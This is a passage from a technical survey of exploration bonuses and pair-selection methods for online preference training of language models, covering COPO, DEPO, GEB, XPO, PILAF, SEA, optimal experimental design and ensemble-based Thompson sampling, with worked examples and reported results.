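Bai and colleagues derive this term from a confidence interval. They assume that rewards are linear in known features and add to the estimated reward a measure of how poorly the data cover the policy's responses. If every response has its own feature, they argue, this measure reduces to the count formula. The match is approximate, because comparisons provide information about differences between responses, which counts of single responses don't record. For the linear version, they prove that regret grows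 with the square root of the number of rounds, but the constant is again exponential in the reward scale.

Literal counting is useless for text, since a long response almost never appears twice. COPO estimates counts with a trick based on coin flips:

1. Each time a response appears, give it a fresh random list of +1s and −1s.
2. Train a small network to predict the list from the response's hidden state, the vector that a fixed language model computes from the text.
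3. For a new response, average the squares of the numbers that the network predicts. This average estimates 1/N.

If a response has appeared once, the network can learn its list exactly, and the average square is 1. If it has appeared 100 times with 100 different lists, the best prediction is their average. The pluses and minuses then mostly cancel, leaving an average square of about 0.01. Paraphrases tend to have similar hidden states, so the network treats them roughly as repeats. This matters a great deal in COPO's experiments, where each of the three rounds used new prompts, making exact repeats unlikely. But the network has learned nothing about responses unlike those in its data, so it may wrongly estimate a high count for a new response.

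Bai and colleagues suspect that the bonus also encourages length, since a longer answer can look new compared with earlier ones. With Zephyr, the average response grew about 5 percent in the last round, and the length-adjusted win rate fell slightly. With Llama 3, however, responses became slightly shorter each round.

### Measuring uncertainty about a pair

DEPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues whose regret bound contains an exponential in the reward scale, assigns uncertainty to pairs of responses. Each response has a feature vector φ, and each pair is represented by the difference ψ = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′). The learner keeps a running matrix of all past comparisons,

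V = λI + Σ ψψᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, and computes the radius √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ) for a new pair. The radius is small if past pairs differed in similar ways and large if they did not.

Suppose φ has two features: how detailed an explanation of the Moon's phases is and how hands-on it is. Let λ = 1. If 100 past pairs differed only in detail, each with ψ = (1, 0), then V is a diagonal matrix with entries 101 and 1. A new pair that differs only in detail has a radius of √(1/101), or about 0.1, while a pair that differs only in how hands-on the answers are has a radius of 1, the same as with no data. Three comparisons of the second kind would reduce its radius to 0.5.

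Now suppose that in all 100 past pairs one answer was both more detailed and more hands-on, with ψ = (0.7, 0.7). The rater may have liked either quality, and the labels can't separate them. The radius reflects this:

| How the new pair differs | Past pairs differed only in detail | Past pairs differed in both features |
|---|---|---|
| Detail only, (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Hands-on only, (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
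| Both, (0.7, 0.7) | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Neither, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

A count of responses would miss this, because the rater had already seen plenty of hands-on answers. The radius is also zero for two answers with the same features, however unusual the answers are, which is appropriate because comparing them gives no information. But the radius doesn't depend on how predictable the rater's choice is. V lacks the factor p(1 − p) found in the information measure of Shen and colleagues, so a comparison with garbled text counts as much as a close contest between good answers.

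Wu and colleagues define uncertainty more generally, without assuming linear rewards. They measure it as the largest disagreement that two candidate reward functions could have about a new pair, relative to how much they disagree about the past pairs. When rewards are linear, the radius is an upper bound on this uncertainty. Their bonus adds the uncertainty to the estimated reward, and they prove that regret then grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, under the KL penalty and many other penalties. This supports Li and colleagues' view that optimism should not depend on the penalty. However, the learner has to solve a difficult optimization problem in every round to find the largest disagreement.

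### Where the features come from

The radius can only be as good as the features used to compute it. DEPO takes its features from *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025). The method runs the response through a fixed language model, averages the last-layer hidden states over all the tokens, and compresses the result to 512 numbers with a random projection.

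Tuyls and colleagues tested these features on problems with checkable answers, without preference labels. A model wrote a large pool of answers to each question, and their algorithm repeatedly picked the answer to check whose features were least like those of the answers already chosen. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this was about 50 percent more efficient than random choice on four mathematics and coding tasks. In a protein design test that used computer predictions instead of laboratory work, the method reduced the average number of checks needed to find a plausible protein from 240 to 7. Averaging the features over tokens was more than twice as efficient as using the last token alone.

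With the features, the weakest models gained nothing or did worse, probably because their hidden states capture less about what a response means. The method also failed to help when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that such sampling produces incoherent answers that look novel in feature space but are rarely correct. A novelty bonus in preference training could also favor incoherent responses, and only the labels and the KL penalty limit this risk.

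### How DEPO turns the radius into a bonus

In its theoretical form, DEPO uses the same bonus as SE-POPO, the policy's predicted chance of beating the sampler, but first adds a multiple of the radius to the predicted reward gap. A policy can raise this number by producing responses that form uncertain pairs. Like SE-POPO's code, the practical version avoids fresh sampling during updates and reuses past pairs. For each one it adds

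σ(β log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)) + b),

where y′ is the sampler's response and b is the scaled radius.

With this change, uncertainty affects training only through the slope of σ, because the radius of a past pair is a fixed number that the policy can't influence. A larger b makes the slope steeper if the policy gives y′ clearly less often than the reference model does, and flatter otherwise. The formula as printed rewards a higher probability for y′, whereas the theoretical bonus rewards a lower one. If the printed sign is right, the term mainly raises the probability of responses that the policy has dropped on little evidence. Zhang and colleagues set out to prevent responses from being dropped this way.

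The effect is small in any case. In the main experiments, DEPO scales b so that a pair with the median radius gets a b of about 0.02, which can change the slope by at most about 2 percent. Most of the term's influence therefore comes from the part that does not depend on uncertainty.

### Did the trained models explore more?

Li and colleagues calculated the log-probabilities, under the reference model, of responses sampled in the last round of training. Policies trained with GEB gave more responses with low log π_ref than a policy trained with DPO. The bonus is supposed to have this effect, but longer answers could also produce it, because every additional token lowers a response's total log-probability. Tuyls and colleagues found a similar result with average log-likelihoods, which are less sensitive to length. When they added their novelty bonus to reinforcement learning on mathematics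 problems, the trained model's answers were less likely under the original model than that model's own answers were. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the trained model's answers were more likely than the original model's.

A lower log π_ref does not imply more variety, since the policy may have moved to different responses without spreading out over more of them. Li and colleagues also measured distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences in a set of responses divided by the total number of n-word sequences. For four-word sequences, the score was 0.8418 with DPO and between 0.8420 and 0.8448 with the three versions of GEB. For two- and three-word sequences, the −π version scored slightly lower than DPO. These differences are tiny, although Li and colleagues describe GEB as generally more diverse. However, distinct-n measures wording across the whole set, so it might not detect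 a change in the kinds of answers the model gives to each prompt.

Moving away from the reference model could also have made the responses less coherent. GPT-4 rated them from 0 (fully coherent) to 3 (nonsense). With the KL penalty, the average was 1.24 for DPO and between 1.08 and 1.32 for the versions of GEB, so the bonus does not seem to have made the responses much less coherent.

Zhang and colleagues instead measured variety in the compared pairs. Their effective dimension, a number between 0 and 1, is high when the feature differences ψ are spread evenly over many directions. It was 0.73 for DPO, 0.75 for XPO, 0.77 for SE-POPO's algorithm and 0.81 for DEPO. The ten largest directions accounted for 69 percent of the total variation for DPO and 59 percent for DEPO. Both measures suggest that DEPO compared a wider range of responses than DPO.

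However, these figures can't all be correct under the paper's definitions. If ten directions contain 69 percent of the variation, the variation is equivalent to at most 10/0.69², or about 21, equally important directions. With 512 features, that gives an effective dimension of at most about 0.04, rather than 0.73. The ranking of the methods may still hold, but the size of the differences isn't reliable. DEPO also uses this feature space to compute its bonus, so a measure based on other features would be a stronger test.

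The clearest demonstration that a bonus can lead to a rare response comes from a simulation by Li and colleagues. It had 1,000 possible responses, and the best one started with a very low probability. After 5,000 rounds of 32 comparisons, DPO had settled on a worse response, while all three versions of GEB had found the best one. Finding the best response is much harder with text, where there are far more alternatives and most unfamiliar ones are useless.

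Li and colleagues also trained a language model on about 12,000 mathematics problems, leaving out those it had solved within two attempts. GEB solved more test problems than DPO, and the gap was larger than on ordinary alignment tasks. The training problems were harder than average, but their correct answers were not necessarily rare, since a problem the model solves 30 percent of the time would be kept about half the time. The result supports using a bonus when correct answers are uncommon, but it doesn't show whether a bonus helps when only one response in a million is correct.

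### How strong should the bonus be?

Li and colleagues recommend tuning the size of the bonus relative to the main loss, because its absolute size varies greatly between versions of GEB. Performance was stable when this ratio was between one hundredth and one millionth. It is surprising that a term a million times smaller than the loss matters, although a small term can still have a relatively large gradient. For their main results, they tried weights from 1 down to 10⁻⁸ and reported the best result, which makes GEB more likely to beat DPO by luck.

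COPO also worked with a fairly wide range of bonus weights. Bai and colleagues tried α = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 with Llama 3, and all three did better than online DPO after three rounds, with 0.1 the best. With the largest value, the policy collected novel responses in the first two rounds, but then almost stopped improving. With the smallest, it collected them more gradually and ended with the lowest score of the three. For VPO, the larger of two weights did better in direct comparisons against online DPO.

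DEPO was much more sensitive to its weight α. The theory sets α to √T, where T is the number of rounds, and this value also worked best in the experiments. Doubling it reduced the average reward on held-out prompts from −1.94 to −3.54, worse than DPO's −2.36 without any bonus. Reducing it to a tenth of √T gave −3.89, which is hard to explain because the method should become more like DPO as α approaches zero. Either the runs vary more than the reported error margins suggest, or the setting changed something besides the strength of exploration.

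Mei and colleagues suggest that future work adjust the weight automatically during training, as do Bai and colleagues. For now, developers have to find a good weight by trial and error. Each trial is a separate training run that collects its own labels, so testing four weights takes about four times as many labels as a single run. The extra labels are easy to get when the rater is a reward model, as it was in the experiments with GEB, COPO and DEPO. With human raters, the search could use more labels than exploration saves.

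## Which two responses should be shown to the rater?

An exploration bonus changes the policy, which indirectly changes which responses get compared. Developers can also choose the pairs directly, by drawing the two responses from different models or by generating many candidates and picking two. Either way, the responses should be neither near-duplicates nor so unequal that anyone could predict the rater's choice.

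In the Moon example, suppose the reference model gives the paragraph about sunlight (A) 90 percent of the time and the lamp-and-ball answer (B) 10 percent of the time. Suppose also that an earlier policy gave each answer half the time. The table shows how often a pair contains both answers, first when the current policy has settled on A and then when it has settled on B.

| How the pair is drawn | Current policy gives A 99% of the time | Current policy gives B 99% of the time | When it works badly |
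|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | 2.0% | 2.0% | The policy has sharpened, so most pairs are near-duplicates |
| Current policy and reference model | 10.8% | 89.2% | The policy has become much better, so it wins easily |
| Current policy and earlier policy | 50% | 50% | The earlier policy is almost the same, or much worse |
| Both from the current policy at temperature 2 | 16.6% | 16.6% | Long responses become incoherent |
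| Best and worst of eight from the current policy | 7.7% | 7.7% | The gap is so large that the outcome is predictable |

A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results, so a temperature above 1 makes rare choices more common. The table applies it to whole answers, but language models apply it to each token. If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of being a mistake that ruins the answer, a 300-token answer has a 74 percent chance of containing no such mistakes. At a temperature of 1.5, the chance of a mistake rises to about 1 percent per token, and only 5 percent of answers contain none. The rater would quickly reject most of the others.

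### A fixed opponent or a fresh one

Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can fail when β is small, so XPO draws one from the current policy and the other from a fixed model. The fixed model makes labels from different rounds comparable. Suppose the policy gives only A in one round and only B in the next. Comparing A with A and then B with B would not show which is better, but comparing each with the fixed model's responses puts both on one scale. The proof uses this to limit how much a new policy can overrate its responses.

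DEPO's developers found the opposite in practice. Zhang and colleagues compared two samplers, with a reward model as the rater:

| Sampler | Win rate, round 2 | Average reward, round 2 | Win rate, round 3 | Average reward, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | 88.6% | −2.84 | 92.5% | 0.21 |
| Previous policy and reference model | 87.8% | −4.09 | 91.7% | −2.63 |

They suggest that the reference model makes comparisons too easy, which is plausible. In their main experiment, the starting model's average reward was −7.92, so by round three the policy was about 8 ahead. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with that lead wins 99.97 percent of the time. However, the samplers' win rates differ by only 0.8 points in round three, and two runs with the same default sampler differ by 0.3 points. The main experiment reached 92.8 percent, and the run in the table was slightly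 lower. The difference in reward is clearer, at 2.84 between the samplers compared with 0.45 between the two default runs.

The mixed version in this experiment used the previous policy instead of the current one, so the experiment doesn't test XPO's sampler. If the first policy is the starting model, as in XPO, both responses in the mixed version's second round came from that model, and the third round used a policy that had been trained only once. The sampler also determines which responses DEPO's bonus acts on. As printed, the practical bonus raises the probability of the sampler's responses, so in the mixed version it would have pulled the policy back towards the reference model.

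*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) provides a cleaner comparison. It uses the DPO loss without a bonus, a reward model as both rater and judge, and three random seeds. The table shows win rates against the reference model on test prompts.

| Sampler | Safe-RLHF, round 2 | Safe-RLHF, round 3 | Iterative-Prompt, round 2 | Iterative-Prompt, round 3 |
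|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | 71.0% | 78.3% | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| Current policy and reference model | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.3% | 82.1% |

On the Iterative-Prompt dataset, comparing against the reference model's responses was useful early on but worked poorly later, as one would expect if these comparisons become too easy. The results on Safe-RLHF don't follow this pattern, and the differences there are small.

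Theory and practice also differ because XPO's theorem covers the worst case over many rounds, while these experiments ran for only three. After three rounds, a policy still gives varied answers to most prompts, so two responses sampled from it are seldom the same. The failure that the fixed opponent prevents may not have time to occur.

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain how ordinary sampling can improve the data it collects. In each round, the learner draws both responses from the current policy and fits the DPO loss to the new batch. A large enough first batch moves the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch contains more of the responses that good policies give, and its labels reduce the remaining error faster. They measure coverage by a number C, which compares how much response features vary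 under the best policy and under the sampler. Suppose C is 1,000, the starting weights are 4 away from the best ones, and the target error is 0.1. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, a learner that samples only from the starting model may need C/0.1², or 100,000 comparisons. On-policy DPO needs about C·log(4/0.1), or 3,700, spread over a few rounds.

The batches must still contain on the order of C comparisons. If the starting model produces the best responses only about once in a million samples, C can be very large, and the improvement may never begin. The analysis also assumes that rewards are bounded and linear in known features.

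### Best and worst of many candidates

Many developers generate n responses to each prompt, score each one with a reward model, and train on the best and the worst. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, two random responses differ by 1.1 on average. The best and worst of 8 differ by 2.8, and the best and worst of 200 by 5.5. At a gap of 5.5, a rater would prefer the higher-scoring response 99.6 percent of the time, so a human label on that pair would provide almost no information.

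The choice of pair matters less when the rater is a reward model that has already scored every candidate. It then affects only how clear a contrast the policy learns from. With human raters, developers would need to pick the pair before seeing any labels, for instance by using the policy's implicit reward.

Wider gaps help only up to a point. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, raised n from 5 to 200 with four models and found that performance fluctuated or fell. They then generated 200 responses per prompt and picked seven of them: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean reward μ and to one and two standard deviations (σ) on either side of it. Training on each of the 21 possible pairings gave 84 policies. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, these were some of the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

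- A response at μ + 2σ paired with one at μ − 2σ gave 48.2 percent.
- The usual pairing of best and worst gave about 3 points less.
- A response at μ + 2σ paired with one at μ + σ gave only 34.6 percent.

The best-and-worst pairs had the lowest training loss but did not produce the best policy, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. Another possible reason is that the worst of 200 responses is often an outlier that the policy would rarely produce again, so learning to avoid it helps little. They instead pair the best of all n responses with the worst of five chosen at random, which let performance improve as n grew, within limits. They describe the worst of five as approximating μ − 2σ, though for a normal distribution it lies at about μ − 1.2σ on average.

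The poor result for narrow gaps is consistent with close contests being informative, because a close contest gives information about the reward, and here the reward model's scores were already known. Using such pairs mostly trains the policy to separate two good answers and avoid one of them. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) also found that DPO learned a more accurate implicit reward after overly difficult examples were filtered out.

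Xie and colleagues provide a rough comparison between choosing from eight responses and drawing only two. Their iterative DPO baseline used two responses per prompt and scored 27.3 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and 24.9 on Arena-Hard. Dong and colleagues used the same starting model and prompts but trained on the best and worst of eight responses, and their model scored 31.7 percent and 23.1. Xie and colleagues warn that separate runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, so this comparison doesn't clearly favor either method, even though choosing from eight required generating four times as many responses.

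No pair-selection method can help if the good response is missing from the candidates. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that in an idealized model, a DPO step leaves the probability of a high-reward response unchanged if the sampler never produces it. In a real network, training on other responses can change that probability but isn't guaranteed to increase it.

### Sampling to correct the DPO gradient

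Shi and colleagues also designed their own sampler, and Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) derived a closely related one in *PILAF*. Both start from a mismatch between the DPO loss and the penalized objective J that it is meant to optimize. The DPO gradient on a pair is proportional to the error in the predicted win rate, whereas the gradient of J depends on the error in the reward gap. For small errors, the win-rate error is σ′(Δ) times the reward-gap error, where Δ is the predicted gap and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. The same small error in the reward gap therefore contributes about 14 times less to the DPO gradient when the predicted gap is 4 than when it is 0.

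The remedy is to sample pairs more often in proportion to 1/σ′(Δ), which equals

2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ).

The 2 corresponds to drawing both responses from the current policy. The exponentials correspond to drawing one response from each of two altered policies:

π⁺ ∝ π·exp(r̂) and π⁻ ∝ π·exp(−r̂), where r̂ = β log(π/π_ref).

The policy π⁺ favours responses that have become more common during training, and π⁻ favours those that have become less common. PILAF draws half its pairs from the current policy and the other half from π⁺ and π⁻. To sample each token from π⁺, it multiplies the current policy's logits (the scores that a network turns into probabilities) by 1 + β and subtracts β times the reference model's logits. For π⁻, it multiplies the current policy's logits by 1 − β and adds β times the reference model's. On average, a PILAF pair takes 1.5 times as much computation to generate as an ordinary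 pair, but it needs no more labels.

Feng and colleagues prove that with the exact version of this sampler, the DPO gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of J, apart from a second-order error. Shi and colleagues prove how fast the error shrinks, assuming that every response has its own adjustable parameter, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner knows the exact gradient. With pairs drawn uniformly from all responses, the largest error in a reward gap after T steps is at most 0.588^T. With their mixed sampler, it is at most 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five steps, these limits are 0.07 and 0.0000002. When the gradient is noisy, as in real training, they prove only that the mixed sampler quickly reaches an error proportional to the noise.

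For language models, Shi and colleagues use a stronger adjustment, with multipliers of 1.5 and −0.5 for one response and 0.5 and 0.5 for the other. After three rounds, their sampler had a win rate of 80.7 percent on Safe-RLHF, compared with 78.3 percent for ordinary on-policy sampling, and 84.4 percent on Iterative-Prompt, compared with 83.5 percent. The difference on Iterative-Prompt is smaller than the variation between seeds.

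Feng and colleagues compared four samplers using Llama 3.1 8B, with a reward model providing only pairwise labels. The table gives J (higher is better). In the iterative setting, the policy answered all the prompts before a round of training, while in the online setting it produced new responses at every step.

| Sampler | Iterative DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −13.68 | −7.11 |
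| Best and worst of eight by implicit reward | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| Current policy and reference model, with XPO's loss | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −12.30 | −6.42 |

PILAF did best in both settings. In the iterative setting, it matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40 percent less training. Pairing with the reference model came second in one setting and last in the other, but that method also used XPO's bonus, so the sampler may not explain those results.

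These samplers do little to find missing responses. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so r̂ is zero and PILAF reduces to ordinary sampling. Feng and colleagues therefore started their comparison after a first round of ordinary training. In the Moon example, with β = 0.1 and a policy that gives A 99 percent of the time, drawing from π⁺ and π⁻ raises the share of pairs containing both answers only from 1.98 to 2.04 percent. With Shi and colleagues' stronger adjustment, the share reaches 3.5 percent. The effect can be larger over a long text because it applies at every token.

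### Choosing the pairs that most reduce uncertainty

Optimal experimental design is a branch of statistics that asks which measurements to make when each one is costly. For preferences, the learner starts with a pool of unlabelled pairs and describes each by the difference z between its responses' feature vectors. The reward gap is then zᵀθ, where θ is the unknown vector of reward weights. If a design gives pair z a share λ_z of the labels, the information per label is

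H(λ) = Σ λ_z·σ′(zᵀθ)·zzᵀ.

The variance of the estimated gap for a pair is proportional to zᵀH⁻¹z. D-optimal design minimizes the volume of the region in which θ probably lies, while G-optimal design minimizes the largest of these variances over all pairs in the pool. The classical versions of both designs leave out the factor σ′.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that neither criterion suits preferences, because a learner that only needs to know which response is better can ignore some large uncertainties. Suppose the estimated gap for one pair is 3, give or take 2, and for another it is 0.2, give or take 0.8. The first estimate is less precise, but its sign is settled. The sign of the second is not. Zhao and Jun therefore divide the uncertainty by the size of the gap and choose the design that minimizes

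max over z of { √(zᵀH⁻¹z) / |zᵀθ| }.

Suppose some Moon pairs in the pool differ only in detail and have a reward gap of 2, while the rest differ only in how hands-on they are and have a gap of 0.2. If both feature differences have length 1, D- and G-optimal design each split the labels evenly between the two groups. Zhao and Jun's design gives about 98 percent of the labels to the hands-on pairs. Estimating both gaps equally precisely would instead require giving about 70 percent to the detail pairs, because each label provides less information when the gap is large. PILAF's sampler favours pairs with large predicted gaps for the same reason.

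The true gaps are unknown, so Zhao and Jun's main algorithm alternates between estimating them and choosing a new design, and drops pairs whose sign is settled. They also give a simpler greedy rule, which always labels the pair with the largest value of

(half-width of the confidence interval) − |estimated gap|.

For the two estimates above, this is −1 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second, so the rule picks the second. In an example with d unrelated pairs, where one has a gap of ε and the rest have a gap of 1, the greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors. Always labelling the most uncertain pair needs about d/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these come to 200 and 10,000 labels.

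Zhao and Jun prove that the leading term in their main algorithm's label count is within a constant factor of the best possible. This factor is about 7 if the gaps in the pool are at most 4, but 373 if they go up to 8, so it also grows exponentially with the reward range.

Kim and colleagues use G-optimal design for online training. Half of each batch comes from the current policy, and the other half comes from a fixed design that spreads prompts and responses across the feature space. They prove that two rounds are then enough, and that the number of comparisons needed doesn't depend on how well the starting model covers good responses. However, computing the design requires considering every possible response to every prompt, which is infeasible for text. The design also ignores quality, so it would include garbled responses if their features were unusual enough. Their language-model experiments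 did not include this sampler.

For training a policy, Zhao and Jun's criterion has a different drawback. It requests the most labels for pairs with nearly equal rewards, where choosing the worse response lowers the reward least. Their guarantee also requires the two responses in every pair to have different rewards. If two quite different explanations of the Moon's phases were equally good, the greedy rule could keep sending that pair to raters indefinitely. Zhao and Jun leave open how the accuracy of a reward model affects the policy trained on it, and suggest designing a criterion that targets the policy directly.

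## Can a model of the reward's uncertainty choose better comparisons?

To choose informative pairs, a learner needs an estimate of its uncertainty about the reward. Optimal design computes this from fixed features, assuming that rewards are linear in them. Another approach is to train a separate reward model that estimates its own epistemic uncertainty, and to request labels where that uncertainty is greatest. In experiments with simulated raters, the labels these methods needed ranged from half as many as their baselines to less than a tenth as many, though choosing better pairs explains only part of the largest savings.

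### Ensembles that keep their disagreements

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score, so it may predict a 50 percent win rate both for two answers that raters have found equally good and for two answers it has no information about. An epistemic neural network separates these cases by taking an extra input z, the epistemic index. Each value of z gives a different reward function that is plausible given the labels. More labels for a pair would add little if these functions agree about it, but could resolve the disagreement if they don't.

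The simplest version is an ensemble, in which z selects one of several small networks. They all take as input the same language model's internal representation of a response. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used ten such networks. Since all the networks learn from the same labels, they could become nearly identical, and the ensemble would then appear certain about responses unlike any in the data. Dwaracherla and colleagues prevent this by penalizing each network for moving away from its own random starting weights.

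Asghari and colleagues pair each trained network with a "prior" network, whose random weights never change, and add the two scores. Suppose the prior networks of three ensemble members give the lamp-and-ball answer scores of 2, 0 and −2. If raters have compared many hands-on explanations, the trained networks learn corrections that bring the three totals close together. Without those comparisons, the networks don't learn the corrections, so the totals stay far apart.

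To check that an ensemble's disagreements were meaningful, Dwaracherla and colleagues compared it with a single reward model after training both on 40,000 labels. The two predicted individual labels about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting several labels jointly. For example, if two raters judge the same pair, a model that assigns all its probability to a win rate of 50 percent predicts a 50 percent chance that their labels agree. A model that assigns equal probability to win rates of 10 and 90 percent still predicts 50 percent for each label, but an 82 percent chance that they agree.

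### Finding the pair with the most uncertain outcome

Asghari and colleagues choose the pair whose predicted choice probability varies most across the ensemble. The following example applies this rule to four answers to the Moon prompt, using three ensemble members and invented numbers.

| Candidate | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: paragraph about sunlight | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
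| A2: paraphrase of A | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| B: lamp and ball | 2.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| G: garbled text | −4.0 | −3.0 | −5.0 |

For each pair, the logistic function converts each member's reward gap into a win probability. The variance is the average squared distance of the three probabilities from their mean.

| Pair | Chance that the first answer wins, by member | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 81.8%, 50.0%, 18.2% | 0.067 |
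| A2 against A | 47.5%, 52.5%, 45.0% | 0.001 |
| A against G | 99.3%, 98.2%, 99.8% | 0.00004 |

For the first pair, the mean is 0.5 and the distances from it are 0.318, 0 and 0.318, so the variance is (0.101 + 0 + 0.101)/3 = 0.067. This is the highest variance of the six possible pairs, so the rater sees B and A.

The rule rejects both kinds of uninformative comparison. The paraphrases have a low variance because the members give them similar scores. The members' estimates of the garbled text's gap to A range from 4 to 6, but the garbled text has an even lower variance because the logistic function is almost flat at such large gaps.

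The variance also falls as labels accumulate, even if the outcome remains hard to predict. If A and B were equally good, the members would all eventually predict a 50 percent chance and the learner would move on to other pairs, which Zhao and Jun's greedy rule might never do.

### Thompson sampling

The variance rule can waste labels on bad answers. If the candidates include two poor explanations that nobody has compared, it may be very uncertain which is better, but finding out would not help the policy give better answers. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, focuses on answers that might be the best. The learner draws one plausible reward function at random and picks the answer that scores highest under it. It therefore tries uncertain answers that some plausible functions rate highly, but not clearly bad ones.

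Double Thompson sampling extends this to pairs by drawing two reward functions and comparing the answers that score highest under each. If both give the same answer, the learner redraws the second function. In the example, B scores highest under member 1, A2 under member 2 and A under member 3. The rater never sees the garbled text, but a third of the comparisons are between A and its paraphrase, A2.

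Dwaracherla and colleagues tested both rules on Gemini Nano, a small Google model, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. For each prompt, the model wrote 100 candidate responses, and the learner chose two of them to compare. A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro acted as the rater. Its labels were deliberately noisy, and on average it would have labeled the same pair the same way twice only about 62 percent of the time.

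Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that passive exploration reached with 30,000. It also did better than the best method that used only a single reward estimate; that method favoured responses with high predicted rewards. The variance rule, which Dwaracherla and colleagues call infomax, did very well early on but later fell far behind. They suggest that it kept collecting information even when that information didn't help identify good responses.

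One prompt shows how uncertainty estimates can help correct a mistake. The simulated rater preferred one response to another 57.5 percent of the time. At times during training, the ensemble's average prediction favoured the wrong response, but its margin of error still allowed for the other response being better. The learner eventually corrected the prediction. The method with only a single estimate made the same kind of mistake and never corrected it.

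However, the language model stayed fixed in this experiment. Dwaracherla and colleagues measured performance by having it write 100 responses and selecting the one the learned reward model scored highest. This tests how efficiently labels improve a reward model, but not what happens as training concentrates a policy on fewer responses.

### SEA adds a changing policy

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, combine an ensemble with online training of the policy. They distinguish between comparisons made by users and those made by paid annotators. When a deployed assistant asks its users to compare answers, both answers should be good, so double Thompson sampling is suitable. Paid annotators can be shown a bad answer if their label improves the final policy.

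For the second situation, their method, SEA, chooses the first response by Thompson sampling. It then picks the candidate whose comparison with the first has the most uncertain outcome, as measured by variance. In the Moon example, if the first response is B, the second is A. If the first is A or A2, the second is B. SEA therefore always tests the lamp-and-ball answer and never compares the two paraphrases.

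The candidates come from the current policy, which trains on a mixture of real and synthetic labels. SEA creates each synthetic label by having a randomly chosen ensemble member pick the winner. These labels need no annotator, and training on them makes the policy more likely to produce answers that individual members rate highly, which gives Thompson sampling better candidates. The ensemble trains only on real labels so that it does not learn from its own predictions.

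Liu and colleagues tested SEA on a summarization task with three Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The rater was a reward model that always chose the summary it scored higher. SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as ordinary online DPO to reach the same win rates. It also did better than XPO and than APL, which chooses pairs by the gap between their implicit rewards. XPO finished slightly ahead of online DPO with the smallest model but behind it with the larger two. APL's advantage over online DPO almost disappeared with the largest model.

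These rankings partly depended on the rater. When GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries instead, XPO finished ahead of online DPO, while APL started well but finished behind it. SEA was still the most efficient.

Better pairs explain only part of SEA's advantage. In tests with the smallest model, using the ensemble to choose pairs improved on online DPO, and adding synthetic labels improved results again. XPO runs don't have these extra labels, so the comparison with XPO doesn't isolate the effect of the exploration strategy. Liu and colleagues also tested a version with a fixed policy, as in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment. That version stopped improving once its reward model had converged, because the policy couldn't produce better responses.

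A further experiment compared three ways of choosing pairs. Double Thompson sampling showed the rater the best responses during training and the variance rule showed the worst, but the variance rule produced a better final policy. SEA's combination produced the best policy of the three. Liu and colleagues suggest that double Thompson sampling often chose two similarly good responses, which gave the policy little contrast to learn from.

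### Putting a price on information

SEA divides the work between two responses, one chosen for its likely reward and the other for what the comparison could teach. Information-directed sampling puts both aims into a single objective. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, choose the policy that maximizes

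expected reward + (λ/2)·(mutual information),

where λ sets the value of information relative to reward. Mutual information measures how much an observation would reduce uncertainty on average. In the Moon example, suppose each ensemble member is equally likely to be right. One label on B against A would then provide 0.21 bits of information about which member it is. A label on A against the garbled text would provide 0.0035 bits, about a sixtieth as much.

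The other response always comes from a fixed baseline policy. The learner also doesn't need to identify the reward function exactly. Qi and colleagues group together reward functions that lead to nearly the same results and treat each group as one possibility. With K groups, the learner has at most log K units of information to learn.

They derive their regret bound from this limit. They first show that if a policy is likely to fall far short of the best one, running it must also reveal a lot of information. Since the total information is limited, large shortfalls can't continue indefinitely. The bound is of order H^(3/2)·√(T log K) for T rounds and responses of H tokens. If the learner treats each response as a single choice and rewards are linear in d features, the bound becomes √(dT), up to logarithmic factors. The regret is averaged over the reward functions the learner initially considered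 possible, so the bound does not cover the worst case.

The bound contains no exponential in the reward range, but this is less of an improvement than it appears. Qi and colleagues assume that the learner's beliefs eventually settle on the true rewards, and add a fixed number of rounds, T₀, to the bound to allow for this. They do not say how large T₀ is, and it could be enormous because a fixed baseline becomes too easy to beat as the policy improves, as in XPO.

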